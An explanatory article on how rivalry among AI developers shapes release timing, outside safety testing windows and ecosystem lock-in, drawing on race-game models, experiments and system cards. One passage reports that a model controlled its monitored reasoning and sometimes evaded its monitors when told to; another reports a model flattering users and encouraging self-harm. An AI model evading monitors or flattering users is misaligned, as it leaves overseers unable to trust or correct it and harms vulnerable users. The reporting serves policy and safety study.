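# How competition between AI developers shapes model releases, safety review and the choice of ecosystem

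## What does it mean to release a model, and what do developers compete for?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or summarising documents. The companies and laboratories that train these models are called developers. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

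Many people use these models inside products built by another firm. A bank that uses a model to run its customer service chat is a deployer, and so is a lone programmer who adapts one to draft legal letters. Developers compete to have deployers build on their models. This competition affects when developers release a model, how long they test it first, and whether they let the public download the weights.

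### From training to release

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model picks up broad knowledge from its data. In post-training, the developer refines it with worked examples and feedback on its answers, alternating between training and testing until the results are good enough. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Testers can start on a checkpoint before training ends, but the finished model may behave differently from the one they tested.

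OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Before the release, the company determined that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even while only OpenAI's own staff use it.

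OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes those safeguards. Staff encrypted the checkpoints and tightened access to them. Before anyone at the company could use Astra for work, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits set by its developer and users. OpenAI at first allowed only restricted use, then gave more staff access to the model as a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision. A monitoring system covered all work in which the model used tools, and it paged employees who could stop a task.

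This stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, including to build the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about it. Internal deployment also affects the public release. OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra with a system based on the one it first ran on its own staff's work.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Developers make judgement calls like this while their rivals are releasing their own models.

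External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, supply part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the usual terms. Evaluators get early checkpoints, in some cases both with and without safeguards, because refusals can mask what a model is able to do. Some also get to read the model's reasoning. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them payment that never depends on the result. They get better access than any customer, but the developer still decides what they see and when, and the time they are given limits what they can find.

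Before launch, the developer adds safeguards around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers. The safety review consists of the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release the model. OpenAI then released Astra in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

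On launch day, OpenAI published the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. It has revised the card several times since, so anyone who relied on it in the first weeks lacked later additions and corrections. Six days after the launch, it added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because the original test had a setup error.

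### Forms of release

Releasing a model can mean anything from letting a few chosen partners use it to publishing its weights for everyone. The key difference for safety is how much the developer can still change or take back after release.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Everything, with no customer to consider |
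| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has vetted | Safeguards, model version, each partner's access |
| Hosted application | The public, through a chat app or website | Safeguards, model version, any user's account, the whole service |
| API access | Programmers whose software sends requests to the developer's servers, usually for a fee per amount of text | Safeguards, model version, any customer's access, the whole service |
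| API access with fine-tuning | Customers who also train an adapted version on the developer's servers | The original model and the adapted versions |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Future versions only; existing copies stay in use |
| Open weights, code and data | Anyone, including people who want to study or repeat the training | Future versions only; existing copies stay in use |

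Developers now usually release their most dangerous capabilities only to selected partners. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* names OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Glasswing and a Google programme for vetted defenders. All three companies offer their most cyber-capable configurations only through these programmes.

The biggest divide in the table is between models that people can download and models that they can't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since reached more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face,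 a site where developers share models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it. Hugging Face can delete files, which stops casual users, but people who already have a copy can keep running it and pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

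Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that restrict commercial use.

The form of release also affects deployers. If a firm builds on an API, the developer can alter the model, raise the price or shut down the service. A firm that downloads the weights can run them on its own machines for as long as it likes, but it has to cover the cost and handle security itself.

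### What developers compete for

Developers compete for revenue from subscriptions and API access. They also want other people to build on their model family. Programmers publish adapted versions of a model, hosting companies tune their servers to it, toolmakers write software designed for it, and engineers learn how it behaves. Together, these make up the model family's ecosystem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observes that communities often form around particular open-weight models, and that the communities' improvements benefit the original developer and entrench its position (quoted in Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats free release as a way to compete for an ecosystem and calls it "strategic market openness".

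An invented example shows how an ecosystem affects a deployer's choice. Suppose a firm can build its product on model A or model B. Without other deployers, A would be worth $100,000 a year to the firm, and B, a slightly better model, would be worth $110,000. Suppose also that every 100 deployers already using a model add $2,000 a year to its value because they bring tools and trained staff. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A has 1,000 deployers and B has 200, so A is worth $120,000 to the firm and B is worth $114,000. The firm picks A even though B is the better model, and its choice makes A slightly more attractive to the next firm.

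A year later B's developer releases a much better version, worth $130,000 alone and $134,000 with its ecosystem. A newcomer would now choose B. The firm already using A would gain $14,000 a year by moving, but it would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, retrain its adapted version and test the product again. Suppose this switching cost is $50,000. The move would then pay for itself only in the fourth year, so if the firm expects to replace the whole product within three years, it stays with A. This is called lock-in, when the switching cost keeps a firm with a model family although a rival would otherwise suit it better.

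*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that switching costs give a seller power over its existing customers, while network effects extend that power to other buyers. Sellers anticipate this power, so they compete hard at the start, using low introductory prices to win customers from whom they can profit later.

### Why an early lead can last

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the standard account of how a lead reinforces itself. In its model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and each make one permanent choice. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, which means that each becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it.

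Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with numbers. With no users on either side, an adopter who prefers B gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff, so this adopter will choose A once A's lead exceeds (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20 adoptions. From then on everyone chooses A, whatever they would have preferred. Until then the lead rises and falls like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Neither technology is better, so the winner depends on the chance order in which adopters arrive. By a formula from probability theory, a technology that gets 10 adoptions ahead has about a three-in-four chance of taking the whole market.

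Arthur's second version allows one technology to be better in the long run. All adopters now have the same payoffs:

| Users a technology already has | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. A is then worth 10.1, while B, still unused, is worth 4, so the second adopter also chooses A. Nobody ever adopts B, although with 90 users it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A with the same number.

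Liebowitz and Margolis make the best-known objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that history matters, but doubt that markets often stay with a worse product when people know of a better one and could feasibly switch. Arthur assumed that nobody owns A or B, but an owner of B could sell it below cost until it had enough users, then raise the price. By an estimate from the table, if A has no users, B's owner must make up a shortfall of 6 for the first adopter and a little less for each one after, about 63 in total, and could earn that back from the next 20 or so. If A already has 90 users, the total shortfall is about 380. So a rich and patient rival can undo a lead, but the subsidy required rises steeply with the size of the lead.

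AI models have owners, many of them rich, so the objection is a strong one here. Puffert replies that it assumes too much foresight, because early on nobody may know which product will turn out better. He adds that firms care who wins even when the market as a whole loses nothing. A developer that believes in lock-in has a reason to hurry, whether or not economists would call the outcome inefficient.

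Arthur's other assumptions fit AI less well. His adopters make one permanent choice, whereas a deployer can split requests between APIs. He also noted in the first version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that two technologies can go on sharing a market if the gains from wider adoption run out. The theory cannot settle how strong lock-in is between AI models, so it has to be measured.

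### The competitors in December 2026

OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) sell access to frontier models that they host. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, competes with them with Grok. Meta built its following among deployers with its open-weight Llama models. Amazon trains models and also rents out the servers on which deployers run other companies' models. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer and publishes the weights of many of its models. Chinese open-weight developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), and Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly at the end of 2025. Some developers offer both closed and open-weight models, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the best closed models less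 than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests, which is close enough for many deployers to treat the two as alternatives.

### Three claims about rivalry

People who worry about this competition tend to make three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that developers release models sooner than they would if they had no competitors. That could be true without any loss of safety, because a developer can also save time by training faster, without changing its testing.

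Whether rivalry shortens safety review is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on how much time and access testers get. Reviews could also shrink for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as software now running tests that people used to run by hand.

Millions of downloads would not establish that free weights tie deployers to one ecosystem after release. A deployer who downloaded a free model last year may replace it with a better one this year, depending on how difficult and expensive it is to switch.

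## Why would a developer release a model before it thinks it is ready?

A developer can usually improve a model by working on it longer, but it earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and a rival may release first and attract deployers who would be expensive to win back. Economists analyse this choice as a game, a simplified situation in which each player's best decision depends on what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of decisions in which no player could do better by changing only its own. This analysis can show when early release would be profitable, but outside evidence is needed to tell whether real developers are in that position.

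### A race between two firms

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies to AI a theory that the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published in 1985 to explain when rival firms adopt a new technology. Two firms start work at the same time, and each chooses a release date t. The quality of a firm's AI model at that date is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

where γ sets the speed of improvement. Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. With γ = 1 it reaches 0.63 after one unit of time, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. A firm's profit is its quality multiplied by its share of the market. Firms prefer early profits to late ones, so Qi multiplies profit by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. With r = 0.1, each unit of delay costs a firm about a tenth of its profit.

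A firm without rivals has the whole market, so it chooses the release time t to maximize e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). It should wait as long as quality grows by more than 10 percent per unit of time, the rate at which delay reduces the value of its profit. The two rates are equal when e^t = (1 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 11, which gives t = ln 11, or about 2.40. Quality is then 1 − 1/11 = 0.91, so even this firm releases a model that it could still improve. Its discounted profit is 0.787 × 0.909 = 0.715.

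When there are two competing firms, the first to release gets a market share of α and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, they get half each. If α = 0.6 and both plan to release at 2.40, each would earn 0.358. Either firm could release a moment earlier with almost the same quality, take 60 percent of the market and earn 0.429. Its rival can foresee this and plan a still earlier date, a process economists call preemption.

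The dates stop moving forward when going first no longer pays better than going second. A firm that goes second has nobody left to beat, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. Going first earns 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which depends on the date:

| Date of the first release | Quality | Profit from going first | Profit from going second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
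| 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.401 | 0.286 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.343 | 0.286 |
| 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.225 | 0.286 |

The first release therefore comes at about 0.72, after less than a third of the development time that a lone firm would take. The same steps give the result for other values of α:

| Market share of the first firm | Date of its release | Quality | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
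| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.322 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.143 |

A small first-mover advantage is enough to cause most of the hurry. If the first firm to release gets 55 percent of the market instead of 50, development time falls by more than half. The first firm gains nothing from this advantage, because it has to release so early that it earns no more than its rival. Both firms would do better if they could commit to waiting until time 2.40. A developer can therefore be right to release a model it knows is unfinished, even if it also knows that the race is costing it money.

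The first release comes earlier when there are more competitors. In Qi's extension to several firms, the leader keeps its share α and the others divide the rest. With three firms and α = 0.6, each follower gets 20 percent and the first release moves from 0.72 to about 0.28. A third firm would probably also take customers from the leader, but even if the leader's share fell to 50 percent, the leader would release at about 0.47, still below 0.72.

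### Weak points in the game

Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date, 0.72, and cites a cluster of four frontier releases in November 2025 as confirmation. This does not fit the game's equation. If both firms released at 0.72, they would split the market and earn 0.238 each, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. The calculation that produces 0.72 assumes that the second firm waits, and in Qi's version with one fast and one slow firm, the slow one does wait. The game therefore predicts one early release followed by a long gap, rather than a cluster, though it may still explain why the first firm hurries.

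The fixed market share is another weakness. In the example with α = 0.6, the second firm arrives with a quality of 0.91 against the leader's 0.51 and still gets only 40 percent of the market, which would take very strong lock-in. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a deployer can change models by editing one line of code. Measured from its fourth week on sale, a frontier version's share of revenue typically halved within 12 weeks and fell by 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of what it lost.

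OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually easily, and its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, where a version probably keeps its share for longer. A developer's position also lasts longer than any one version. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put a developer ahead of its main rivals, its lead in capability shrank by 40 to 50 percent a year, but the extra revenue carried over into its later versions. If being first has lasting value, it is more likely to come from this carryover than from the first version itself.

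The most serious problem is safety. Qi sets the harm from releasing a model of quality q at (1 − q)², so harm always falls as development continues. By this measure, a release at quality 0.51 does about 29 times as much harm as one at 0.91. The best release date for society is 2.64 if harm has a weight of 1, and 3.29 if it has a weight of 10. A lone firm's date of 2.40 is not far from these, which would make rivalry the main cause of premature release.

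That result depends on using one number for both capability and safety. OpenAI had to tighten its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra because the model might be very good at attacking computer systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that danger rises with capability, because stronger models are more prone to develop unintended goals and harder for people to keep under control. In Gan's model, safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability. If this is right, three more months of testing make a release safer, while three months spent making the model stronger may make it more dangerous. Releasing a weak model early could even be less harmful than releasing a stronger one later.

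### Waiting for a rival's mistakes

Rivalry can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods. Each firm has a technology that may be unsafe, and can either release it in the first period or test it and decide in the second. Releasing the technology reveals whether it is safe. If it is, the firm earns a profit of 1 per period while it has the market to itself. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster, and the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. The tests never flag a safe technology as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. A firm that releases first, and whose technology proves safe, keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

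Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that each technology has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, that a disaster costs the firm 4.5, and that tests catch every fault. The two technologies are partly alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their faults, and profits in the two periods count equally. Releasing without a test then has an expected result of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 in the first period. The firms would do best together if both waited. Their expected profits over both periods depend on how much of the market an early firm keeps:

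| Share kept by the first firm | If the rival waits: release now / wait | If the rival releases now: release now / wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.484 / 0.440 | 0.390 / 0.296 | Both release now |
| 60% | 0.412 / 0.440 | 0.390 / 0.368 | Both release now, or both wait |
| 55% | 0.376 / 0.440 | 0.390 / 0.404 | Both wait |

At 70 percent, each firm does better by releasing now whatever its rival does, so both rush and each gets a payoff of 0.390 instead of the 0.440 it would get if both waited. At 60 percent, a firm wants to rush only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute rushing in this situation to a fear of missing out. A believable rumour about a rival's launch could start such a race even though both firms would rather wait.

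The opposite happens when tests are poor and the two technologies share the same faults: both firms wait, though they would earn more by releasing together. Each would rather learn from its rival's release, which is free and the best test available. Suppose that both technologies are safe or both are unsafe, that the chance of a fault is 28 percent, and that tests catch 70 percent of faults. The first firm keeps 70 percent of the market and a disaster still costs 4.5. If both firms release now, each expects to earn 0.090, and if both wait, each expects 0.039. If only one releases, it expects to lose 0.036, while the firm that waits expects to earn 0.216. Each firm therefore expects to do better by waiting, whatever its rival does.

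Choi and colleagues find that, for a fixed first-mover advantage, the effect of competition depends on how risky the technology is. At low risk, competition makes the two firms rush. At higher risk, it makes them wait more than would maximise their joint profits. At very high risk, neither firm would release early in any case. Waiting that lowers the firms' profits can still be best for society if a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the two firms.

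Similarity between AI models also gives a developer reasons both to wait and to release early. A rival's experience is more informative when the models are similar, which favors waiting. But similarity also makes it more likely that both firms have safe products and will compete for the same customers, which makes a head start more valuable.

The game's optimistic result about learning depends on assuming that the first period reveals every fault and that the firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. In practice, faults can stay hidden for months. OpenAI could withdraw its hosted GPT-4o in 2025, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. Its rivals would still learn from the mistake, but the harm would continue.

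### Competing through frequent releases

Developers release new versions repeatedly, so a game with a single release leaves out many of their decisions. Zhang and colleagues include the cost of each release, which covers evaluation, safety work and setting up servers. If a developer's capability improves steadily, releasing every small improvement would cost too much, so the developer waits until the next version would attract enough extra business to justify the expense. A higher release cost makes it wait longer and release a bigger improvement. By this reasoning, an expensive safety review could make releases less frequent without making them more rushed.

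That calculation treats rivals' behavior as fixed. In a further game, two equal developers decide every month whether to release a version at the current frontier or keep selling the old one. Demand in the game is based on the OpenRouter data, where small differences in capability move many customers. Capability is measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between the models on sale. A developer with 27 percent of the market rises to 46 percent if it gets 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals, and drops to 14 percent if it falls 0.3 behind.

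If a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of annual revenue, each of the two developers releases four to six times a year. Each release comes one or two months after the rival's, and the lead changes 8 to 12 times a year. If a release costs 4 to 6 percent, each developer waits five or six months after its rival's release. Between 1 and 3 percent, no stable pattern was found, because each developer's best response keeps changing the other's.

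In practice, the leading developers also make four to six releases a year. The spacing of those releases fits less well. In the sales data, the leading developer's frontier releases typically come one week after a rival's. Developers may be timing their launches against each other, but many gaps this short would arise by chance, because rivals release comparable models more than once every two weeks.

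In the monthly game, a planner acting for society would release more often than the competing developers do, and a cartel would release less often. Qi reaches the opposite conclusion about competition because each firm in Qi's game releases only once, so a firm that hurries permanently gives up quality. Even if harm to outsiders were ignored, the best release date for society in Qi's game would be 2.40. In the monthly game, the frontier advances at a fixed pace whatever the developers do, so releasing quickly doesn't reduce quality and gives deployers a better model sooner. The monthly game also leaves out harm to outsiders, so it shows what deployers gain from frequent releases but not whether those gains exceed the risks.

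### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A developer can also save time by doing less safety work from the start. The best-known early analysis of this choice is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The online overview *Racing Dynamics* summarises the model's equilibrium as one in which teams cut precautions when competitors seem close to a breakthrough. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can better information about each other's progress. Although a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, one that sees a rival just behind has a clear reason to take fewer precautions.

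*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) develops this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

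They also find that once the number of firms passes a certain point, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, shows the logic. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if no catastrophe follows, that a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. Winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, a firm that stays out expects 0.4 × −20 = −8. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −5, so it joins.

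This argument holds only if the rival goes ahead regardless and the risk stays the same. If the firm could bring the chance of a catastrophe below 25 percent by staying out, it would lose less than 5 by doing so, and staying out would be the better choice. A developer that says it has to race because others will is therefore making a factual claim that its own restraint would change little. The claim is more plausible for one of ten equal competitors than for one of two. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms can even sustain a joint slowdown if the danger is high enough.

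Concern about safety can become a reason to hurry. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a developer that considers its rivals less careful and concludes that it must beat them. Tan's example is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that being at the frontier gives the company more influence over the industry's safety standards. If several developers each consider themselves more careful than their rivals and hurry for that reason, they speed up the race that worries them.

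Gan tries to separate the desire to win from the tendency to ignore risks that fall on others. Three laboratories in the model divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. They progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when they race, and would take 69 under a rule that maximised their joint payoff. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk if racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if the chance is 25 percent. The rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

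The 18 months and the 75 percent are hypothetical figures that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories in the model would choose to race at that speed. The model can show how the two motives combine, but it provides no independent evidence that competition is this strong.

### Experiments with people and language models

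All of these games assume that firms calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race instead. Participants played in pairs, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a participant forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

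Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set out the payoffs in full. The participant who is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and a tie splits it. Each round also brings a small payment:

| Own choice | Payment if the opponent chooses Safe | Payment if the opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing Unsafe pays more in every round, but the winner can lose all their earnings for it. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Only this maximum differed between groups.

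In a race of nine rounds, two participants who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Someone who always chooses Unsafe against such an opponent wins 121.6 before accounting for risk. The expected winnings are about 109 if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 49 if it is 60 percent and 12 if it is 90 percent. Based on expected winnings alone, always choosing Unsafe against a careful opponent makes sense only in the low-risk group. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

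Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants facing a 90 percent maximum chose Unsafe about as often as those facing a 60 percent maximum. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not committed to testing.

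The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, their odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, although this link was weaker in the fullest analysis.

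The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with slightly more Unsafe play among those who were ahead. Position in the race also resulted from participants' own earlier choices, so those who fell behind may have differed from those who led.

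The rules offer a simple explanation for any effect of falling behind, since only the winner, or both players in a tie, can lose their earnings. A participant who is far behind and expects to lose can choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment without risk. But a company in second place can still face lawsuits and lose customers if its product does harm.

Pham and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models as players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Describing the same game differently could change a model's choices. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also reacted differently to opponents and to their own position in the race. A language model's choices in such a game are poor evidence of what a person or company would do.

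A framed game, in which the instructions present the choices as a technology race, can vary one condition while holding everything else constant, so it is useful for studying how people react to a rival. How players respond to an opponent's Unsafe choice is relevant to developers because their managers also watch what competitors do.

The game cannot show how often or how much companies cut safety work. Its participants played alone for a few rounds, while a release decision involves executives, engineers, lawyers and safety staff who expect to meet the same rivals again. The game's options were also labelled Safe and Unsafe, and players knew the maximum risk, whereas developers often disagree about which choice is safe and do not know the odds. Above all, an Unsafe choice could set back only the participant who made it, while the most worrying cases in theories of racing are those where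 a developer puts other people at risk.

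## How much time do safety reviewers get before a release?

If competition shortens safety review, outside testers should get fewer days with a model before its release. No public register records those days, so the evidence comes from system cards and evaluators' reports. Michael Chen gathered much of it in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which covers models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the original documents. The entry for GPT-4.5 matches that model's system card, in which OpenAI (2025) states that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days.

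### Documented testing times

The table below adds three later models to Chen's list. OpenAI's system card covers GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for the next version. Anthropic offers the third model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to approved partners and with relaxed safeguards. Its entry is based on a Financial Times story relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

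Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio studies catastrophic biological risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. The last column treats five working days as one week.

| Release | Model | Evaluator | Documented time | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | Unknown |
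| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | 50 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | METR | 12 days | 9 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
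| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Less than a week | Up to 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model | 5 |
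| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | Reportedly no access before release | 0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | October 26 to November 13 | 15 |

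The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days. Chen left out models whose testers disclosed no duration, so the list may not represent the industry. It could be biased in either direction, because developers have a reason to publicise a long testing period and evaluators have a reason to mention a short one when explaining limited results.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls the same period "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. None of the 2025 or 2026 review windows in the table is that long. GPT-5 came closest. METR got its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before the release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks.

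Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer can use it to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, but it can also show this in other ways, so a shorter window doesn't by itself break the law. Both documents describe how long a good evaluation takes, but a developer's own staff may have had much longer with a model than the outsiders in the table.

### From months to days?

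In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had just days for o3. According to a summary in The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the work was less thorough and lacked resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

The report also criticised OpenAI's testing methods. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt a model for misuse, such as to help develop a biological weapon. These checks require custom data, extra training and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee objected that staff were testing checkpoints instead of the models the public would get.

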